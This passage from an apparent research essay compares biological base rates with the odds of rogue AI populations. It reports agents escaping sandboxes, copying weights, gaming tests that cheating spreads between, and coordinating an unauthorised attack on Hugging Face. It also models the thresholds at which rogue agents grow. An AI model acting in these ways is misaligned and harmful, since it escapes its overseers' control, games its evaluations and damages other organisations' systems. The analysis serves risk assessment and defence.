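Some lineages form a tumour and then stall. Pathologists often find small, unnoticed cancers of the prostate or thyroid in people who died of other causes. The 40% lifetime incidence counts only diagnosed cancers, so it leaves these out. Including them would raise both that figure and p for forming a tumour. But screening also finds some tumours that would never have caused trouble, so the 40% overstates the share of people with a dangerous one.

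To spread to another organ, a tumour cell has to leave its neighbours, survive in the blood and grow somewhere new. Calabrese and Shibata asked whether this process, *metastasis*, takes extra mutations. Metastatic colorectal cancer is less common than cancer that has stayed in or near the bowel, and it appears somewhat later in life. They could match this pattern by raising the number of mutations required from 6 to 6.5, though they admit that half a mutation has no clear biological meaning. They could also match it by keeping six mutations and assuming that fewer genes can contribute to a cancer that spreads, so that some tumours could spread from the start and others never could.

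One study found that 97% of a metastasis's mutations were also in the original tumour. This is only weak evidence that a tumour needs few or no extra mutations to spread. If a cell turns cancerous when the patient is 78 and a surgeon removes a metastasis two years later, the two tumours have had only the last 2.5% of their lineage's history to diverge. They would share most of their mutations even if the metastasis had needed one or two extra mutations to spread.

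Few of the tumour cells that enter the blood start a new tumour. When researchers inject tumour cells into the bloodstream of mice, typically well under 1% do. But a tumour can keep releasing cells for years, so even tiny odds per cell can add up. Tiny odds per instance add up in the same way when companies start new AI instances every day. Removing a tumour early helps partly because it stops the tumour from releasing more cells.

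## Whether more units mean more success

The formula for at least one success assumes that p doesn't depend on the number of units, N. But p could rise with N if units help each other, or fall if defences improve as the population grows. Units may also all meet the same obstacle, in which case adding more achieves little. Biologists have measured how the odds change with numbers, for animals released together and for cells in bodies of different sizes. Researchers have begun to measure how the abilities of a group of AI agents grow with its size, and there is a recent mathematical model of what that could mean for a rogue population.

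### How many animals it takes to found a population

*Propagule pressure* is the number of individuals that people release in a place and how often they release them. (A propagule is anything that can become a mature organism, such as a seed, an egg or an adult animal.) The National Academies' *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk* explains the curve that invasion biologists often use for its effect, which comes from Leung, Drake and Lodge (2004), in *Predicting invasions*. For independent individuals, the curve is the formula for at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is one individual's chance of founding a population. Writing a for −ln(1 − p) turns this into 1 − e^(−aN). The full curve adds an exponent, c:

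chance that the population establishes = 1 − e^(−aN^c).

When c is 1, individuals act independently. When c is above 1, each individual contributes more in a larger group. Ecologists call this an *Allee effect*, after W. C. Allee, who showed with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. For example, animals in a very small group may struggle to find mates or food. In the strong form of the effect, groups below a certain size shrink.

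The difference shows up most clearly in small groups. Here a is set so that 50 animals have a 50% chance under both curves.

| Animals released together | Independent (c = 1) | Allee effect (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 3% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 75% | 94% |
| 200 | 94% | over 99.9% |

With c = 1, the chance that at least one population establishes is 75%, whether 100 animals arrive together or in ten separate groups of ten. With c = 2, the chance is 94% if they arrive together but only 24% if they arrive in ten groups. The size of the largest group then matters more than the total number of units.

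*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) pooled 56 studies of how the number of organisms released affects whether they establish a population. On average, larger releases were more likely to succeed in every subset of the data. The clearest figures come from 11 experiments in which researchers started populations of different sizes and tracked which survived. A tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 11. If ten founders had a 20% chance, 100 would have about a 74% chance.

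The number of individuals released mattered most between 10 and 100. Groups near the bottom of that range usually failed, and groups near the top usually succeeded. Cassey and colleagues therefore advise governments to reduce the number released to single figures or zero.

Independent individuals would produce much the same pattern, even though it looks like a threshold. Under the c = 1 curve, a tenfold increase in numbers multiplies the odds of success by about ten when success is unlikely, and by more when it is likelier. The measured multiple was 11, with a 95% interval from 7 to 18.5, which gives little sign that the animals needed each other. Allee effects make intuitive sense but have been hard to document, according to the National Academies chapter.

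### What the bird records can bear

*Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* (Moulton and Cropper, 2019) argues that the historical evidence that larger introductions succeed more often is poor. Among the 832 recorded bird introductions it examined, those of 2 to 10 birds succeeded 28% of the time and those of 11 to 100 birds succeeded 34% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

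They also distrust the records, which usually give the total released for each species and place but not the number of years it covers. One total is more than four million pheasants. People often released game birds where the species was already thriving, to give hunters more to shoot, so in those cases the large number was a result of success rather than its cause.

A reply, *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, reanalyses the same 832 introductions and finds that the number of birds released has a clear positive effect on success. It notes that success is low for all releases of 2 to 10 birds, so comparing those releases with each other reveals little. It also corrects how Moulton and Cropper handled groups of very different sizes, and cites earlier work in which early success did not consistently lead to further releases.

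The reply makes a convincing case that the number of birds released matters, but the effect it reports is much weaker than in the experiments. Releasing ten times as many birds multiplies the odds of success by about 1.4, or by 2.6 after allowing for the type of bird and the place. If each bird had an independent chance of success, the odds would rise at least tenfold. Even according to the reply, a large release cannot make up for an unsuitable place.

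Poor records can also hide a real effect. King and Reed (2016), in *Successful population establishment from small introductions appears to be less common*, traced 23 reported successes from fewer than 30 birds back to the original sources and could confirm only two. For many of the others, people had released more birds nearby or nobody had recorded the number. One of the two began with about a dozen canaries on Midway Atoll in 1910, but people had removed the island's cats and then fed the birds for years. If similar errors affect the 832 introductions, the 28% figure for small groups is too high.

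### When every individual meets the same obstacle

Dung beetle releases in Australia show how much the place where a species is released can affect whether it establishes. Between 1969 and 1984, government scientists released beetles across the country to clear cattle dung from pastures. They reared the beetles in laboratories, screened them for disease and recorded how many they released. Duncan (2016) analysed the results for two species in *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success*.

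The beetle *Onthophagus gazella* established in 223 of 293 releases. The number of beetles released, which ranged from 53 to 7,380, made almost no difference to the outcome, but temperature made a large one. All 37 releases failed where the wettest three months averaged below 15°C, and all 172 succeeded where those months averaged above 25°C.

The number of beetles mattered more for *Onitis alexis*, because sites differed less in how well they suited it. The average beetle had about a 0.19% chance of founding a population. At that rate, 60 beetles would have an 11% chance and 2,000 would have 98%, roughly as the formula for independent individuals predicts.

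The formula fails for *O. gazella* because every beetle at a cold site faces the same cold. Suppose half of all sites are too cold for any beetle to succeed, and at the rest each beetle has a 5% chance. The average chance is 2.5%, so the formula gives 100 beetles a 92% chance of success. The true chance is about 50%, and releasing a million beetles would not raise it above that. Likewise, if no current AI instance can get past a safeguard, running more instances would not help.

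However, if the site is suitable and arrivals continue, even an Allee effect may only delay establishment. *No saturation in the accumulation of alien species worldwide* describes a simulation in which a species could establish only if enough individuals arrived within a set period. This requirement delayed the build-up of established species but didn't otherwise change the model's results.

### Cancer in large and small animals

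Comparing cancer rates across species tests this over a far wider range of N. In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that people have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet do not get vastly more cancer. This is known as *Peto's paradox*.

To see how strange it is, suppose that every mammal's cells had the human chance of starting a cancer over a lifetime, about 1 in 59 trillion. A person would then get 0.51 cancers on average, which gives the 40% lifetime risk. An Asian elephant weighs about 50 times as much as a person. Whales weigh about 1,000 times as much as people and mice about a thousandth as much, according to *Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk*. If the number of cells is proportional to weight, the prediction is:

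| Animal | Cells compared with a person | Average number of cancers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1/1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| Person | 1 | 0.51 | 40% |
| Asian elephant | 50 | 26 | over 99.9% |
| Whale | 1,000 | 511 | over 99.9% |

Only about one elephant in 120 billion would escape cancer. Differences in lifespan make the puzzle worse. If a cell needs six mutations to become cancerous, living 30 times as long could multiply its risk by up to 30^6, or 729 million.

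Real elephants get cancer much less often than this. *Paradoxical indeed* (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found malignant tumours in 0.4% to 14.6% of Asian elephants. Even at the higher rate, an elephant cell would be about 160 times less likely to start a cancer than a human cell. That comparison is rough, because vets and doctors find cancers in different ways.

Researchers disagree about whether larger species get more cancer. *From mice to humans*, a 2026 review, cites a comparison of many species that found no correlation between cancer risk and either size or lifespan. But two recent analyses found a link. One of them, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), drew on 16,049 post-mortems on animals from 292 species and found that tumours were more common in heavier species. For malignant tumours, the link appeared only after the researchers allowed for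 the length of pregnancy.

In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) analysed 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Earlier studies had usually compared the share of animals in each species that had cancer. Butler and colleagues instead modelled the number of cancers directly, allowing for how many animals vets had examined. They found that malignant tumours were more common in larger species in all four groups, and concluded that the paradox was false.

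Among birds and mammals, cancer rises only slowly with body mass, by one estimate roughly as mass to the power of 0.126. A species 1,000 times as heavy as another would have about 2.4 times as much cancer (95% interval 1.2 to 4.6). If every cell had the same odds of becoming cancerous, the heavier species would have up to 1,000 times as much. The odds per cell must therefore be about 420 times lower in the heavier species.

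Each doubling of body mass goes with about 9% more cancer and a 45% drop in the odds per cell. This is close to the case in which p halves whenever N doubles, so the expected number of successes stays the same.

Compton and colleagues make essentially this objection. Peto's puzzle was about the enormous size of the predicted increase, so a modest increase doesn't resolve it. Simons (2025) agrees in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*. They are right, and the dispute is largely about what the term "Peto's paradox" means. Butler and colleagues also think that birds and mammals evolved better control over cell growth as they became larger.

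Their evidence for that is weaker. They found less cancer in species whose ancestors had changed size quickly, and estimated that an Asian elephant has the cancer rate expected of an animal a tenth of its size. But Compton and colleagues note that this measure of size change counts shrinking as well as growing. A small species with large ancestors might just have inherited its ancestors' defences.

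Better evidence comes from large animals' defences against cancer. Elephants have 20 copies of TP53, a gene that is mutated in over 90% of human oesophageal cancers. Bowhead whales are unusually good at maintaining their DNA, according to *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026). *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* reports that the number of mutations that build up in the body's cells varies only about threefold across mammals, while body mass varies 40,000-fold. Some of this similarity may be a by-product of size, because large animals' cells have a slower metabolism, which may cause fewer mutations.

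### Tall people and large dogs

Within a species, larger individuals get more cancer. *Adult height in relation to risk of cancer* followed 22.8 million Korean adults and found that the tallest fifth had a 28% higher risk than the shortest fifth, after allowing for age, sex, smoking and other factors.

This is roughly what we would expect if every cell had the same odds of becoming cancerous. The tallest fifth of a population is typically about 10% taller than the shortest fifth. If the number of cells rises with the square of height, as weight roughly does among adults, the tallest fifth have about 21% more cells. If it rises with the cube of height, as it would if tall and short people had the same proportions, they have about 33% more.

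The match could be partly a coincidence, because growth factors such as the hormone IGF-1 make people taller and may also promote cancer directly. *A growing link* concludes that IGF-1 can't be the whole explanation, because most of the genetic variants that link height to cancer are unrelated to IGF-1. It also cites modelling in which the number of cells accounts for the link in most cancers, but the link in melanoma is stronger than cell numbers predict. *Body height and the excess cancer risk in men* found the most consistent links in cancers of the skin and blood, tissues whose cells divide rapidly throughout life.

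Larger dog breeds also die of cancer more often, and no other cause of death studied becomes more common with breed size. People created many of these breeds within a few centuries by selecting for appearance or usefulness, leaving little time for stronger defences against cancer to evolve.

*The real war on cancer* describes a model by the biologist Nunney that predicts both patterns. As a species grows larger over many generations, animals that die of cancer before they finish breeding leave fewer descendants, so selection favours stronger defences. But a tall person has much the same defences as a short one and more cells to protect.

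A company that runs ten times as many copies of a model with the same safeguards is like the tall person. If the copies act independently, each copy's chance of success, p, stays the same and the expected number of successes rises tenfold. For p to fall as it did in elephants and whales, somebody has to improve the safeguards. Developers can do that deliberately and much faster than evolution can, but elephants and whales are not evidence that they will, because we see only the large species whose defences kept pace with their size. Other lineages may have died out or stayed small because their defences lagged.

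### A population threshold for AI agents

AI agents might also help each other, which would make p rise with N. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, October 2026) gives a mathematical model of this. A unit in the model is an active AI system that can help add more units to the population, so a copy of an AI model that nobody is running doesn't count.

They begin with agents that work alone. In each interval, every unit makes one attempt to add more. An attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ units on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its existing units, for example because defenders shut them down. The expected change in one interval is

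N(κq − μ).

The population grows if q is above μ/κ and shrinks if q is below it. N affects how many units the population gains or loses, but not whether it grows. If q is below μ/κ, a population of a million units shrinks at the same percentage rate as a population of ten. This matches the rule for branching processes, in which a line can survive only if each unit leaves more than one successor on average.

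Next, suppose that all N units cooperate on a single attempt, which succeeds with probability J(N). A success adds κ units *for each existing unit*, so the expected change is N(κJ(N) − μ). The direction now depends on N, because a larger group is more likely to succeed. Crawley and Tanaka use the curve

J(N) = 1 − (1 − J₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where J₀ is the chance of success at a population size N₀ that somebody has tested, and β measures how much cooperation helps. The population grows once J(N) exceeds μ/κ, which happens at a critical size of

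N₀ × ((1 − J₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β).

In one example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that a joint attempt succeeds 10% of the time. The group needs a 20% success rate to grow, so it shrinks and the model appears safe. With β = 0.035, doubling the population cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4%. But the gains add up over repeated doublings, and the success rate reaches 20% at a critical size of about 463 agents.

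The next table uses the same example and assumes that the population loses 10% of its units in each interval and that a success adds one unit for every two that exist.

| Units cooperating | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Expected change per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −5% |
| 100 | 16% | −2% |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 28% | +4% |

The agents are equally capable in every row. Under this strong Allee effect, a hundred separate groups of 100 agents would all tend to shrink, while a single group of 10,000 would tend to grow and would therefore be more dangerous.

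Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory. They did not measure the parameters in any real population, and they make several assumptions:

- the mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the population grows;
- a successful attempt adds units in proportion to the existing population, and the resources for new units never run short;
- the population loses the same share of its units whatever its size;
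- twice as many units do twice as much useful work;
- each further step of searching for a way to succeed resolves the same share of the remaining failures, but costs a constant multiple of the step before.

The model gives different results if the fourth assumption is wrong. If agents duplicate some of each other's work, the critical size in one version rises from 463 to 1,714. If useful work levels off in large groups, the critical size is about 550, but with a slightly lower β no population would grow at all. If large groups get in each other's way, a population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 units.

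The threshold is also very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka estimated values of β from 0.025 to 0.069, using published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. In the example, those values give critical sizes from about 1,800 down to 88. Each estimate rests on three data points, and the test doesn't measure whether agents can add units to a population. Crawley and Tanaka treat these results only as a check that the model is not obviously wrong.

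This sensitivity can help defenders too. If they raise the share of units lost by half, the required chance of success goes from 20% to 30%, and the critical size rises from 463 to about 21,000. But if the agents improved, so that 16 of them succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, the critical size would fall to about 90.

The equation describes an average, so real populations would not have a sharp threshold. When all the units share one attempt, they succeed or fail together. With the losses and gains in the table, a success multiplies the population by 1.4 and a failure by 0.9. A group of 350 is below the threshold, but it has about a 19% chance in each interval of a success, which would carry it past. A group just above the threshold could also dwindle after a few failures.

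The assumption of a constant loss rate could be wrong in either direction. Crawley and Tanaka suggest that larger populations might be easier to detect and so lose a larger share of their units. But larger populations might instead lose a smaller share. The National Academies chapter describes an experiment in which Kramer and Drake found that insect larvae preying on water fleas created an Allee effect. A predator needs time to handle each meal, so a larger group loses a smaller share of its members.

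Human defenders could also be limited in how many rogue instances they can shut down. Suppose they can shut down at most 100 a day, and the rogue population would otherwise grow by 10% a day. A population below 1,000 would shrink and one above 1,000 would grow, even if the instances never cooperate.

Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled settings, and measure how success changes with group size. Developers would have to repeat this for each new generation of models, because more capable agents need fewer partners. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but it has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16.

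## Whether biological rates carry over to AI systems

There are few measurements of how AI agents fare at any step, and values of p from species or cells are a poor substitute, because a base rate is evidence only about cases of the same kind. Biological rates don't carry over well even within biology. The tens rule's 1%, for example, is far below the 25% recorded for vertebrates that people moved between Europe and North America.

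Borrowing a biological rate means choosing an analogy, and that choice determines the answer. If an AI instance is like a species under the tens rule, 100 million instances produce about a million successes. If it is like a cell, with one chance in 59 trillion, the same 100 million have about a 1 in 600,000 chance of producing even one. Biology gives no way to choose between the two, so a precise estimate based on a borrowed rate can look like a measurement when it mostly reflects the author's choice of analogy.

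AI instances also differ from cells and species in ways that change the odds of success. Many instances share identical weights, and they can plan and wait for a better moment to act. An instance can pass on what it has learned in a message, without reproducing. A developer can simultaneously retrain or switch off every copy it runs, which was not possible with the muskrats.

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, points out that bacteria pass small rings of DNA to one another, sometimes across species, much as useful strategies can spread between AI agents with no common lineage. Chassang thinks the comparison doesn't extend to forward-looking reasoning, and suggests comparing rogue agents with insurgents instead, a small group of strategic actors who depend on staying hidden in a much larger population.

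A record of failures is harder to interpret when the agents can plan. If seeds land on bad soil and die, each death is evidence about the soil. But AI instances that can plan might behave well only because they have no good opportunity to do otherwise, and they would then be recorded as harmless.

Theories may carry over better than rates. Chassang ran a simulation in which AI agents managed 100 farms. Each agent followed a short written constitution, traded crops to make beer, and chose how much beer to send to humans and how much to spend on expansion. Sharing beer with humans slowed a farm's growth, so evolutionary theory predicted that agents that simply shared would lose out to selfish ones, and they soon did. The theory also predicted that sharers could hold out if they traded only with agents that followed the same rule. These agents lasted longer but eventually collapsed. A second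 version of the theory, which allows for a finite population and continual changes to the constitutions, helps explain why.

A theory from biology correctly predicted some of the direction of change in a game that Chassang designed partly to suit the theory. This result doesn't support using a rate from biology for AI systems.

### What shared weights do to the odds

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model, and there is a 50% chance that training left a dangerous flaw in it. If the flaw is present, p is 1% for every copy. Otherwise p is 0, so the average p is 0.5%.

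If 1,000 unrelated units each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%. For the copies, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.99^1000), or about 50%. More copies can't raise it above 50%, because half of the time there is no flaw to find.

| Number of instances | At least one success, independent units | At least one success, possible shared flaw |
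|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 39% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

Sharing a flaw makes almost no difference while successes are rare. It matters once there are enough instances to make a success likely.

However, if any of the copies succeed, many probably will. Both populations of 1,000 average five successes, but the copies produce either none or about ten. The chance of ten or more is about 3% for independent units and 27% for the copies. Defenders who could handle two or three rogue instances at a time might prefer the independent units, even though they would almost certainly produce at least one success.

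Shared weights also make testing more informative. If the developer runs 500 copies and all of them are harmless, the chance that the flaw is present falls from 50% to about 0.7%, and the chance of any success among the next 1,000 copies also falls to about 0.7%. This is because a flawed model would rarely pass so many trials. For independent units with a known 0.5% chance each, 500 harmless trials would be luck, and the next 1,000 would still have a 99.3% chance of producing a success.

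This works only if the test resembles later use. If the flaw appears only in a situation that never came up in the 500 trials, the trials provide no evidence about it, and every copy may fail together when that situation arises. A new version of the model also needs its own trials.

The cells in a body share a genome, but they mostly become cancerous one at a time, because the mutations that lead to cancer usually arise separately in single cells. The exception is an inherited mutation, like the damaged APC gene that people with FAP carry in every cell. A flaw that training leaves in an AI's weights resembles an inherited mutation, while a problem that arises during one conversation resembles a mutation acquired later.

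Counting AI products separately can hide how much they share. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A flaw in the weights would be present in both, though Fable's extra safeguards might stop some of its effects.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

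Researchers can measure a rate on the AI model in question instead of borrowing one from biology. Jones and colleagues developed a way to do this for behaviour too rare to appear in an ordinary test. They estimate the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by using the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. A query that looks safe from a single answer may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour.

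Most of the danger usually comes from the few worst queries, so the forecast is about how bad the worst query gets as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the probability threshold that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that −log Q(n) shrinks as a power of n, and they fit this curve to the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

Suppose, for example, that Q is one in a million for 100 queries and one in 10,000 for 1,000 queries. Ten times as many queries cut the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If the pattern holds, the next exponents are 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19:

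| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

A developer who tested only 1,000 queries would probably never see the behaviour, but could still forecast that at least one query among a million would produce it fairly often.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of queries, including one of requests to Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 of these requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried for these requests, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. Forecasts that are too low are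 more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as acting as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions. Some answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its weights elsewhere. The forecasts for the worst instructions were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one.

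This is a base rate for cases of the same kind, but later queries must closely resemble the test queries, and they would not if attackers adapted to the model. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take a factor of a million. The forecasts also cover only the first step.

### Misbehaviour in tests and in logs

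Newer models have been tested in settings where they act instead of answering questions. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape from *sandboxes*, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

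At a rate of 39%, seven independent trials are enough for a 95% chance of at least one such act, compared with 96 trials at 3.1%. The improvement is large, but either rate would make an act of this kind practically certain across thousands of similar trials. These rates also cover only the first step, since reaching outside a weak sandbox doesn't show that an instance could keep running after someone noticed.

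The twelvefold drop is a reason not to apply biological rates to AI systems, because Anthropic changed the rate for a whole line of models by releasing a new version. But the drop may overstate the improvement. Suspicions of being in a test appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic said that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

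Rates calculated from logs of models' actual behaviour are much lower. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic found three of them in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, a rate of one in 47,000, and the fourth in a batch that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as serious, which lowered the rate to one in 120 million.

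Neither figure measures the chance that a Claude instance goes rogue. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The incidents therefore share a cause, and the rate in other tests with the same mistake might be far higher than one in 47,000. The lower rate comes mostly from adding transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely.

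The search could also have missed cases. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them, but Claude models may tend to overlook the same kinds of misconduct that they commit.

### Success rates for self-copying

Palisade Research tested a later step, in which an AI agent gains copies, and published each model's success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but both were copying the weights of Qwen, an openly available model, instead of their own. Among the Qwen models, which copied themselves, a large one succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts and a smaller, newer one in 33%.

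Palisade ordered the models to take this step and chose weak targets, so these rates give the chance that a unit succeeds under easy conditions once it has decided to try. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the best models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, so any measured p for this step may soon be out of date.

R, the average number of successors per copy, depends on how many machines each copy attacks as well as how often an attack succeeds. If every copy attacks two suitable machines and succeeds 81% of the time, R is 1.62 and the population grows. At a 6% success rate, each copy would have to attack 17 machines to replace itself. In one Palisade test, an agent copied itself from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes per successful hop. On real networks, R would also depend on how many machines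 are vulnerable and how quickly defenders respond, neither of which the tests measured.

Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known attacks. If they are right, the chance that an instance turns rogue by itself matters less than the number of people willing to use one for attacks.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

These rates all describe individual agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much agents influence each other in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or stop and report the problem.

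In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

One sentence in the instructions also had a large effect. When the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. Both groups had the same weights, so this model has no single rate of cheating.

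An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. Seeing a cheat may have shown them how to do it and made cheating seem acceptable.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, growing about 40% per round. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

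Chassang's comparison with insurgents implies that the surrounding population can help by reporting what it sees, and Vaid's results partly support this. In one experiment, a warning from an honest agent cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. But the warning had to come early, because once the record listed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

About 80% of the agents in these experiments ran on one OpenAI model, so the rates mostly describe that model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, and doesn't conclude that Claude models are immune to copying them.

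Cheating on a programming problem is a mild form of the first step. The experiments matter more because they change what counts as a successor. If a rogue instance can persuade instances that are already running, its R could exceed 1 even while people control every copy.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, built an epidemic model around this idea. A clean session of an AI agent may turn rogue by itself or after contact with a rogue one, and it may later recover. In the simplest version,

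R = d × q,

where d is the average number of sessions that a rogue session passes its work to before it recovers or someone stops it, and q is the chance that a recipient carries on with the harmful plan. When R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one session reaches 1/(1 − R) sessions on average, so R = 0.8 gives five.

They estimated something close to q in 20 simulated workplace tasks. Four models caused prohibited harm in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks. When the models inherited a half-finished task in which another agent was about to do something harmful, they carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases. A rogue session would need more than 2.5 contacts to keep an outbreak going if q were 40%, but only slightly more than one if q were 95%.

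The experiment tested a single handoff, so it shows that agents are susceptible but not that an outbreak would sustain itself. Wu and colleagues used a modified model to help write the harmful histories, and real messages between agents might be less persuasive.

The low rate on ordinary tasks is also limited evidence that the true rate is low. A model that did no harm in 20 trials could still have a true rate as high as 13.9%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harmless trials, and showing it is below one in a billion would take about three billion. The formula for at least one success requires p to about that precision when N is in the hundreds of millions.

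### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws when the agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, set up an unauthorised message board, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to cheat on the test.

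OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

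If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, about 4% joined the board and 2.3% joined the attack. The agents did not act independently, so these percentages are not values of p. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon took part. If each had joined with an independent chance of 2.3%, only about 12 would have. Selection explains some of the difference, because agents on the board were already breaking the rules. But agents often joined because others were doing it and it might help the group, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

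The agents had several causes in common, including the model. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same work, Greenblatt (2026) names an internal OpenAI model as the main one involved and attributes about 5% of the activity to another, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Another factor was the kind of task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scoring system would check how they had reached their answers, and much of the attack was an attempt to learn how to fool that check.

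Influence was also uneven across agents. While active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Counting the 700 attackers as 700 separate attempts would be badly wrong.

Yet the copies did not all behave alike. Some agents found the board but refused to take part, and one reasoned, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Others tried to stop the transfer of private data. Identical weights made the agents similar, but their behavior also depended on what each had read and done.

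The attack went further along the chain of steps than any of the laboratory tests:

- The agents persisted. OpenAI's security team cleared an earlier message board in early July without realising its significance, and agents had built a new one by July 8.
- They gained access, including administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. They did not make full copies of themselves, and new recruits came from batches of agents that OpenAI kept launching.
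- They did limited harm. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took some private data, but OpenAI's customers lost nothing.

Then they failed. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, many of the runs had already ended, and an alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the rest. OpenAI isolated the main model's weights, which stopped every copy at once.

Chassang argues that ideas, rather than agents, were reproducing in this case. An early agent passed its findings and its mistaken belief about the scoring to a successor, which recruited others. This is more like the spread of cheating in Vaid's networks than the growth of a tumour, because the number of agents depended on OpenAI throughout.

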